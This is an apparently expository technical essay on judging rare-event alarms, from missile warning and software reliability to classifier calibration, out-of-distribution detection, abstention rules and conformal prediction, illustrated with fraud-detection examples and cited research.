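*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty in later calculations, and warns that using the upper limit for caution can backfire. In missile warning, for example, someone who has seen 300 false alarms and no wrong confirmation might assume an error rate of 1% to be safe. If the true rate is 0.1%, this makes an alarm confirmed by both sensors look about 4% likely to be real when it is actually 27% likely. Leaders would then be more likely to dismiss a real attack.

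Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical, because the last few bugs appear so rarely. For one program, finding the last bug that would need to be removed would take an estimated 340,000 years.

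An alternative is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, moderately reliable programs combine into an extremely reliable system, but Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot confirm independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but a mistake common to both might make them fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing lasts less than a million hours, so the testers would probably never see a joint failure. They could easily conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

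Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they find the same parts of a problem hard.

Ashmore (2014) is a little more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. Part of a warning system might qualify, such as a program that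 judges only serious alarms. But someone would have to invent realistic test alarms, and before June 1980 probably nobody would have included one caused by a chip that turned zeros into twos. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds.

### The calculation may be wrong

A very low probability can also come from a flawed argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

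P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall estimate is then about a thousand times higher than the report's, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

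The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unknown mistake could just as easily make the risk lower as higher, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Figures close to certainty have almost no room to rise, so the 97% in the crisis table is more likely to be too high than too low. Allowing for a shared fault brings it down to 77%.

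The shared-fault calculation has this structure. The designers argue that a false confirmation happens one time in 1,000, but a 1% chance that both sensors have the same weakness far outweighs that figure. Ord and colleagues' remedy is similar to the two-sensor rule. They use a second argument that does not depend on the first, which makes it less likely that both are wrong but cannot reduce that chance to zero.

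### Why a low base rate does not justify ignoring alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies Bayes' rule to software that looks for hackers. His example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will be false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

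Catching fewer intrusions has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. With the lower false alarm rate, a drop in detection from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that such systems are limited by how well they suppress false alarms. Many of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson also expected people to stop paying attention to the alarms. Research on power stations and other industrial plants suggested that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. An intruder can exploit this. He mentions old advice to burglars to strike while a building is in normal use, because the guards will be accustomed to false alarms.

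*Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes a 2012 break-in at Y-12, a nuclear site in Tennessee. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke in and set off an alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the uranium store heard the intruders hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers.

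The officers were probably right that any single alarm was very likely false. But they mistakenly treated that as a reason not to look, when looking would have taken a few minutes. The hammering was a second piece of evidence, and they explained it away separately instead of considering it together with the first. Shulman had a similar worry about missile warnings. Wright quotes him as saying there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

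*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before a warning deserves attention. It cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch without a large set of trials to support their estimates. Critics object that someone could then forbid almost anything by describing a big enough catastrophe, a problem known as *Pascal's mugging*. This is a fair objection to acting on a wild claim without evidence. It is a much weaker objection to calling a radar station to check an alarm from a working sensor, even if the alarm has only a one in 2,700 chance of being true.

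The principle cannot justify a nuclear launch on the same odds, because a launch in response to a false alarm would itself be catastrophic. When the stakes are high on both sides, the case for finding out more is stronger than the case for either launching or dismissing the alarm.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* formalises this middle course for intrusion detection. Responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper works out how long a security team should wait after a signal before acting on it. The best rule is difficult to apply in many real settings, but in simulations a simpler version performed better than several rules that organisations often use.

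## Why a classifier's confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

The calculations so far have treated an alarm as a yes or no with a known error rate. Most modern classifiers also produce a score. A fraud model might give a payment a score of 97%, which looks like the posterior probability of a scam. Engineers can usually adjust the score until it is close to a real probability on inputs that resemble the training data, but the adjustment often fails on unfamiliar inputs, where the classifier can give a wrong answer a very high score.

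### From an input to a score

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the amount and time of a payment or the brightness of each point in an infrared image. Each layer multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces one number, or *logit*, for each possible answer. A formula called *softmax* then turns the logits (*z*) into positive scores that add up to 1:

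score for answer *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all the answers)

If the logits are 3 for "scam" and 0 for "genuine", the score for "scam" is about 95%.

This formula does not ensure that 95% of payments given a 95% score are scams. Training pushes the scores towards the true probabilities, because it penalises the network for giving the correct answer a low score. With unlimited data, the network with the lowest penalty would score every case at its true probability, but real training data is limited. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by making the logits larger. That raises its confidence without a matching gain in accuracy on new cases. The average confidence of a 110-layer image network was well above its accuracy, while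 the two were roughly equal for a much smaller and older design.

Softmax also has no output for "neither". If someone shows a dog to a network trained only on cars and trucks, it will still divide 100% probability between the two, and it may assign nearly all of it to one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites research that attributes this overconfidence to the most common building block of modern networks, which lets the logits keep growing as an input moves further from the training data.

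### Measuring and repairing calibration

A classifier is calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. To check this, engineers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct. A *reliability diagram* plots one against the other, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a diagonal line. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

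ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − confidence|

The most popular fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the scores best fit labelled examples kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the logits 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the 95% score drops to 82%. On one network that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

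Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores in a model with two possible answers, so a bank that always investigates its 1,000 highest-scoring payments would investigate the same 1,000 afterwards. The scaling matters when somebody acts on the score's value, for example by refusing every payment above 95%.

This repair can backfire when events are rare. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 0% or 100%. This can easily happen when the calibration set is too small to include a hard case. One simple safeguard is never to let the repair increase confidence.

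### A good average can hide bad high scores

Suppose a fraud model scores a million payments, 100 of which are scams. The figures are invented.

| Average score in bin | Payments | Scams expected from the scores | Actual scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015% | 999,000 | 15 | 15 |
| 5% | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 40 |

The ECE is only 0.0055%, even though a bank would automatically refuse all 100 payments with scores around 95%, and 60 of them are genuine. A useless model that gave every payment a score of 0.01% would have an ECE of zero.

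One alternative is the *maximum calibration error*, the gap in the worst bin (55 percentage points in the table). Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, but *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because bins with few cases make it unstable. Both positions are reasonable. With 100 payments in the top bin, chance could easily move the share of scams by 10 points either way, but a gap of 55 is clearly real. The measure would be almost useless for serious missile alarms, because there were only four in 18 months.

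Solar flares are a real example of the same imbalance. *EVEREST* (2026) tests a forecasting model on 71,625 periods without a large flare and 104 with one. The expected calibration error is 0.0097 for the quiet periods and 0.4236 for the flares. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) also reports much larger calibration errors for patients who have a medical condition than for those who do not. These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem, because they sort cases by what happened. Even a perfectly calibrated 60% forecast will look 40 points too low if we examine only the times a flare occurred. In the flare study, high-confidence forecasts were mostly right.

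*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test for forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall. The test checks whether a forecast gave the right chance of exceeding a high threshold and, for outcomes above it, whether the forecast was right about how far above they would be. A forecast can pass the ordinary tests and fail this one. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes penalizing such errors during training. A bank could apply the same test to forecasts of its largest fraud losses if it had enough cases to evaluate.

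Errors can also cancel out between different kinds of input. A fraud model might be overconfident about house deposits and underconfident about payments to crypto exchanges, yet look well calibrated on average. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) developed a method that searches for such groups of inputs without being told what they are. They found differences of this kind in many of their tests on twelve language models, though some models were overconfident or underconfident in much the same way on all inputs.

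### Three ways the inputs can change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) showed that good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to altered data. Later research has clarified which repairs work for which kinds of change.

**The event becomes more or less common.** A classifier's score has the base rate of its training data built into it. Engineers often add extra copies or synthetic examples of a rare event so that the model has more to learn from, and *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examines how this damages calibration. Suppose half the payments in the training set are scams. A payment whose features are 90 times as likely in a scam would then get a score of about 99%, when its real chance of being a scam is one in 112. (Leaving the data alone is not a complete solution, because *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced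 classification* (2025) finds that scores become more inflated as the event becomes rarer in training.)

This change is the easiest to repair:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds / training prior odds)

If scams double from 100 to 200 per million payments, a score of 50% should become 67%. This correction works as long as scams and genuine payments each look the same as before. It also requires knowing the new base rate, which a bank can estimate from customers' reports but a missile-warning centre can only guess.

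**The inputs look different.** Suppose a bank that uses a classifier to detect scam payments takes over another bank with older customers. Engineers can use *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new customers' payments. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for this method. A payment with given features must be as likely to be a scam as it was before, and the training data must include enough payments like the new ones.

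Bad weather can break the second condition. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud added. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost every model became more overconfident. Temperature scaling did not fix the overconfidence. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

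Models pre-trained on satellite and aerial images did worse than those pre-trained on everyday photographs, making confident mistakes about 2.4 times as often on the most strongly affected images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the specialised models had learned to ignore disturbances in the image, so their confidence stayed high even after the cloud had hidden the information they needed. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a specialised model will be safer.

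Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar images. For one of them, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. But altered images tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and the models' original underconfidence had partly offset this. Under the two most severe levels of distortion, every calibration method tested left another model, EVA, worse calibrated than with none.

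Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models and tested them on real changes, such as new hospital scanners. The best approach was to start from large pre-trained models, calibrate several separately and then average their scores. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set helped. But improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data.

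Averaging did not solve the problem in the cloud experiment, probably because Lehmann and colleagues varied only the final layer, so all five models in each group shared the same underlying network and its mistakes.

**The event takes a new form.** Suppose fraudsters start asking victims to send several small payments instead of one large one. The old data contains few such scams, and most payments that fit this pattern were genuine, so the model gives the new scams low fraud scores. Reweighting the old data cannot fix this with so few examples. The bank needs new labelled examples, and it has to rely on other evidence until victims report the scams.

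These changes can affect the scores in the same way but call for opposite responses. If the number of high-scoring payments doubles in a week, scams may have become more common, so each alarm deserves more trust, or a popular new shopping app may have changed how genuine payments look, so each alarm deserves less. The bank can't tell from the scores alone which has happened, so it has to investigate a sample of the payments and find out how many were scams.

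### Training for an attack that has never happened

A missile-warning centre's satellites record test launches and space launches, so the centre has real examples of rockets but none of a nuclear attack.

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, expect designers to fill this gap with simulations. The simulations would depend on intelligence about foreign missiles, so any mistake in that intelligence would enter the training data, and there may be too few real launches to expose it. Their example is a model that misclassifies a new North Korean missile because it was overtrained on Russian and Chinese ones.

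Calibrating such a model on more simulated attacks would mostly test whether its predictions match the simulator's labels. If the simulations were too easy, the model might make no mistakes on them, and ordinary temperature scaling would then push its scores to 0% or 100%.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would help if one dataset had a flaw that the others didn't. But if every dataset came from the same intelligence estimates, the algorithms would probably share their worst mistakes, much as separately written programs do. His other suggestion, to check the AI's conclusions against independent sources, seems more useful.

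The problem is harder when an opponent is trying to fool the classifier. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power is more likely to forge signals that hide a real missile attack, while a smaller state or terrorist group might forge signals of an imaginary one to start a war between others. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that carefully altered inputs can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that an opponent could also tamper with the training data. Training the network on examples of such altered inputs makes it less vulnerable to them but does not make it immune.

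Calibration offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the inputs, because it describes how often a classifier is right on inputs that nobody selected to cause errors. If a classifier is right 99 times out of 100 when its score is 99%, an opponent will look for the case it gets wrong and send that one every time.

### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work, and fail

An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. Most detectors reuse the classifier. Some take its *features*, the numbers from the layer just before the logits, and measure how far they are from the features of the training examples. Others use the classifier's scores and treat an input as unfamiliar if the highest score is low.

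Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. The first measures whether the features are unusual, and the second measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. An ordinary photograph containing two objects can leave the classifier unsure, while a new kind of object can get a high confidence score.

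In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so it gave them almost the same features. A detector that used features to spot unfamiliar images scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across a wider set of 14 image models, score-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In the cloud experiment, 85% of answers under the heaviest cloud were wrong, but withholding only low-confidence answers would have let through nearly every answer.

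Li and colleagues go through the usual remedies:

- Larger models help, but slowly. Even one trained on images from across the internet produced features for new and familiar objects that partly overlapped.
- Training the network to be unsure about unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- An extra "something else" category works only for things that resemble its examples. A network that learned this category from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as something else, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
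- Disagreement between several models fades as the training data grows, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.

Another approach is to model the training data and flag any input that is improbable under that model. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from a different distribution also depends on how probable the input is under that distribution, and the designer usually has no model of it.

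A detector can give a useful hint that an input is unfamiliar, although Li and colleagues call the whole approach misconceived. If it flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by 8, which is respectable evidence. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, since it lowers those odds by only about a third.

However, most of the detector's flags would be wrong, as with any alarm for something rare. If one payment in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one flag in 126 would be correct. It would make more sense to run the detector only on payments the bank was already about to refuse, because there are far fewer of them to check.

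A detector of unfamiliar inputs would also miss a good forgery, because a forgery is made to look familiar. The simulated attack that reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979 was designed to resemble a Soviet attack. A classifier trained on such simulations would probably have given it a high score, and a detector would have had nothing unfamiliar to flag. A detector might have caught an input like the sunlight on clouds in 1983.

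### What an unfamiliar input means for the alarm

Designers should trust both high and low scores less when the input is unfamiliar. In the earlier scam example, a payment had a one in 112 chance of being a scam if the model flagged it, and about a one in 99,000 chance if it didn't. If a payment is so unusual that the model's answer carries no information, the chance is the base rate of one in 10,000 whether or not the model flags it. That is much lower than the usual chance for a flagged payment, but about ten times the usual chance for an unflagged one. The chance doesn't fall below the base rate, because a useless score is not evidence that the payment is genuine.

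An alarm's unfamiliarity is evidence that it is false only if false alarms are more likely than real events to look unfamiliar. For a nuclear attack, the opposite may be true. Suppose any real attack would look unfamiliar, since none has ever happened, and that half of false alarms do too. Unfamiliarity would then double the odds that the attack was real. Nobody knows the true proportions, but a system that dismissed every unfamiliar alarm might well dismiss the first real attack.

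## Rules for when a classifier should withhold its verdict

A classifier should abstain when abstaining does less harm, on average, than the mistakes it would otherwise make. The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) for machines that read printed characters, some of which were too worn or smudged to identify. The rule requires exact probabilities, which no real classifier has, and much of the later research is about how to do without them.

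### Chow's rule

Suppose an event has probability *p* of being real. A false alarm costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and abstaining costs *c* whether or not the event is real. A correct verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- answering "real": (1 − *p*) × *F*
- answering "not real": *p* × *M*
- abstaining: *c*

The classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *c* the loss from abstaining, *F* the loss from calling a false alarm real, and *M* the loss from dismissing a real one. The classifier answers "real" if *p* is above 1 − *c*/*F*, answers "not real" if *p* is below *c*/*M*, and abstains in between.

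When both errors carry the same loss, abstaining is useful only if its loss is less than half that of an error, because a classifier that always picks the likelier answer has an expected error rate of at most one half. The table shows what happens as the losses from errors change, with the loss from one abstention set to 1.

| | False alarm | Miss | Answers "not real" | Abstains | Answers "real" |
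|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error costs | 5 | 5 | below 20% | 20% to 80% | above 80% |
| False alarm far costlier | 1,000 | 5 | below 20% | 20% to 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| Miss far costlier | 5 | 1,000 | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 80% | above 80% |

The harm from each type of error affects only one threshold. If a false alarm would be very harmful, acting requires stronger evidence, but the evidence needed to dismiss the alarm does not change.

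If both errors are terrible, the classifier should abstain on almost everything. If a miss and a false alarm were each 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, it would abstain whenever the chance that an alarm was real fell between 0.1% and 99.9%. The serious missile alarm discussed earlier had a one in 2,700 chance of being real, or about 0.04%, so the classifier would dismiss it. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as abstaining, the classifier would abstain.

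Under the same rule, a bank can treat two payments with identical fraud scores differently because the amounts differ. Suppose a phone call to the customer costs the bank £5, and refusing a genuine payment costs £20. For a £2,000 payment, the bank should call if the chance of a scam is between 0.25% and 75%, so it should call about a flagged payment with a one in 112 chance (about 0.9%) of being a scam. For a £200 payment, the lower threshold rises to 2.5%, so the bank should let a payment with the same score through.

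Chow's fixed cost of abstaining doesn't fit most alarms, since a delay usually does more harm when the event is real. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) lets the cost depend on the true outcome. In one of the paper's examples, each error costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.3 if the event is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The classifier should then abstain when the probability that the event is real is between 12.5% and 75%. With a flat cost of 0.2, the range would be 20% to 80%, so the varying cost makes the classifier dismiss fewer alarms and act on more.

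### When the probabilities are wrong

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which they call impossible to know in practice. The requirement is a little weaker than this suggests, because the classifier only has to put each case on the right side of the threshold. If the upper threshold is 80%, for example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

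This offers some reassurance at a threshold of 80% but very little at 99.9%. By the rule of three, checking the 99.9% threshold would take about 3,000 cases above it with no mistakes.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage in classifying images from several remote sensors.

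### Selective risk and coverage

Often nobody can quantify the harm of abstaining, but designers can still measure how much accuracy they gain by abstaining more. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that get a verdict, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those verdicts. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives a *risk-coverage curve*.

The table describes an invented classifier that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases if it answers them all. The last column gives the risk for a perfect selector, which would withhold every wrong answer before withholding any right one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this ideal as its benchmark.

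| Coverage | Verdicts | Wrong | Selective risk | Ideal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 950 | 76 | 8% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 900 | 54 | 6% | 0% |
| 70% | 700 | 21 | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The first 100 abstentions prevent 46 mistakes, which is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about twice as bad as an abstention. Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% takes another 200 abstentions and prevents only 11 mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 18 times as bad.

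A designer can also choose a point on the curve by setting a limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies how to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk below a target. A target of 3% would mean 70% coverage here. If people can review only a limited number of cases, the designer can cap abstentions instead, as in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Staff who can review 100 of every 1,000 cases would allow 90% coverage, with a selective risk of 6%.

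A classifier can stay within an overall cap on abstentions and still abstain on most cases of the rare class. Guan and colleagues tested an overall cap of 30% on data in which 8% of cases were positive. With equal error costs, an older method abstained on 73% of the positive cases and recognised only 26% of the remaining positives. With abstentions instead capped at 30% within each class, their own method abstained on 28% of the positives and recognised 83% of the remaining ones.

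Selective risk can also hide errors on a rare class. If 100 payments in a million are scams, a program that labels every payment genuine has full coverage and a selective risk of 0.01%, but it misses every scam. The designer of an alarm therefore needs separate curves for false alarms and misses, or one curve that weights each mistake by the harm it causes.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows how to calculate the error rate of his ideal rule from how often the system abstains at each threshold, without knowing the right answers. In practice, working out the error rate still requires the right answers, because real scores are not exact probabilities.

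### Confidence thresholds and learned deferral

A *confidence threshold* is the simplest way to build a selective classifier. The designer picks a confidence score, such as the highest softmax output, and calculates it for labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. The designer then chooses the threshold that gives the desired risk or coverage on those examples. In use, the classifier abstains whenever the score is below the threshold.

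This method is based only on how likely the classifier is to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also takes into account whether the person who would take over is likely to do better. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, describe it as training two parts together, a predictor that answers cases and a rejector that chooses which ones to pass to the person.

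For each training example, the designer needs the correct answer and some record of how people answer such cases. Training adds up penalties for the predictor's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's time and mistakes on the rest. To reduce the total, the rejector has to learn which cases the person handles enough better than the predictor to justify the time a review takes. A payment that neither the model nor the bank's investigators can classify reliably may stay with the model, while one that the model classifies with only slight uncertainty may go to an investigator who almost always gets that kind right.

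A bank can train a rejector on many past investigations. A missile-warning centre has records of officers rejecting false alarms but none of officers judging a real nuclear attack, so a rejector trained on its records would learn only how officers handle false alarms.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For a guarantee of 90% and 999 labelled examples kept out of training, it works as follows:

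1. For each example, take the probability the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high result means the true label surprised the classifier.
2. Sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, calculate the same figure for every possible label, and include each label whose figure is no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, the figure for its true label is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 900, in which case the set includes the true label. The argument works for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

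When there are two labels, the classifier gives a verdict only if the set contains exactly one of them. With a cut-off of 0.6, the set includes any label with a probability of at least 40%, so a payment scored at 55% "scam" and 45% "genuine" gets both labels. With a cut-off of 0.3, a label needs at least 70%, so a payment scored at 60% and 40% gets neither. Singh and colleagues treat both results as abstentions and send the case to a person.

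Selective risk can exceed 10% even when the 90% guarantee holds. Suppose 30% of cases get both labels. Those sets always contain the true label, so all the errors fall on the other 70%, and about 14% of the verdicts could be wrong. Casacuberta and Kanade add that typical conformal methods don't limit how often the set contains both labels. A program that always returned both would satisfy the guarantee but never give a verdict.

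### A guarantee that fails the rare class

The guarantee is also only an average over all cases. If 100 of 10,000 payments are scams, a 90% guarantee allows 1,000 sets to leave out the true label, and these could include the sets for all 100 scams.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, give a formula for the damage:

rare-class shortfall = common-class surplus × (common cases / rare cases)

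In a test on models that predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, the prediction sets contained the true label 90.2% of the time overall and 98.1% of the time for the common class, a surplus of 7.9 points. There were 3.26 common cases for each rare one, so the rare class should fall short by about 26 points, to about 64%. The measured figure was 64.8%. In another dataset, about 8% of the drugs had failed clinical trials because they were toxic, and the sets contained the true label for only 4.2% of those drugs.

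This happened even though the models that Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov considered for the blood-brain task were well calibrated, with expected calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10, and the overall guarantee held.

The usual fix, called *class-conditional* or Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calculate a separate cut-off for each class using only examples of that class. Singh and colleagues compared it with ordinary conformal prediction on 15 datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and medical diagnoses, with a target coverage of 90%. They used seven types of model and three calibration settings, and repeated each combination ten times.

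| Method | Rare cases whose true label was in the answer | Cases on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on error costs | 80.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Separate cut-off for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separate cut-offs with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% |

Ordinary conformal prediction did much worse on the rare class than a plain cost-sensitive threshold, even though it abstained on an eighth of all cases. In the truck data, where only 1.7% of records were real failures, ordinary conformal prediction with gradient-boosted decision trees included the true label for fewer than 1% of those failures.

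Separate cut-offs fixed the problem, but partly because the classifier abstained three times as often. An answer with both labels counts as a success in the table, although somebody still has to work out which label is right. A bank with a million payments a day could not investigate the 383,000 that would get both labels.

The repair also needs examples of the rare class, and Singh and colleagues warn that the cut-off becomes unstable with fewer than about 30. The ranking argument implies an absolute minimum of 9 real cases for a 90% guarantee and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. With no real nuclear attacks to calibrate on, the method could meet its guarantee only by including "attack" in every set, so it could never rule an attack out.

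### Choosing when to abstain on changed inputs

Conformal guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration examples. Confidence thresholds also fail when the inputs change, because an unfamiliar input can still get a high score. In *Know When to Abstain*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Heng and Soh (2025) look for a better score to threshold.

They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. It implies that the best score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an input is among the cases the classifier gets right than among those it gets wrong. The classifier withholds its verdict when this ratio falls below a threshold. For any share of right answers that a designer is willing to withhold, this rule lets through the fewest wrong ones.

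Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from distances. They split the training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compare the new input's features with its nearest neighbours in each group. An input much closer to past successes than to past failures gets a high score. Another version fits a set of Gaussian distributions to each group and measures the distance to those instead. They then combine either distance-based score with the gap between the two highest logits.

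They tested these scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on six changed versions of it, such as sketches and images with added noise or blur. They mixed each changed version with the original photographs. The classifiers were CLIP, which matches images with text, and EVA, whose calibration on distorted images came up earlier. A third test used Amazon product reviews from a changed test set.

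The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that a perfect selector scores 0 and random abstention scores about 1.

| Score | CLIP, average of 7 image tests | EVA, average of 4 image tests | Changed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Best new combination | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.387 |

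The new scores also beat four other baselines that use logits or distances, and one that combines the two. But the gain is modest over the logit gap for images and tiny over softmax for reviews. A different combination scored best in each column, so a designer who had to choose one in advance might get slightly worse results.

Most of the improvement on images came from replacing the softmax score with the logit gap. That change would not help an alarm with only two labels, because the two scores then rank every case in the same order. Only the distances could help, but they require examples of the classifier's past mistakes, and there may be almost none for a very rare event.

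### Where the remaining mistakes come from

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real selective classifier and the ideal one into five parts:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so no classifier could be sure of the answer.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- Its scores may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- The sample used to choose the threshold or measure the error may be small.
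- Training may be imperfect, or the inputs may have changed since.

The gap is provably no larger than the sum of these parts. The parts can overlap because a better model usually also ranks its answers better, so the sum does not measure exactly how much each part contributes.

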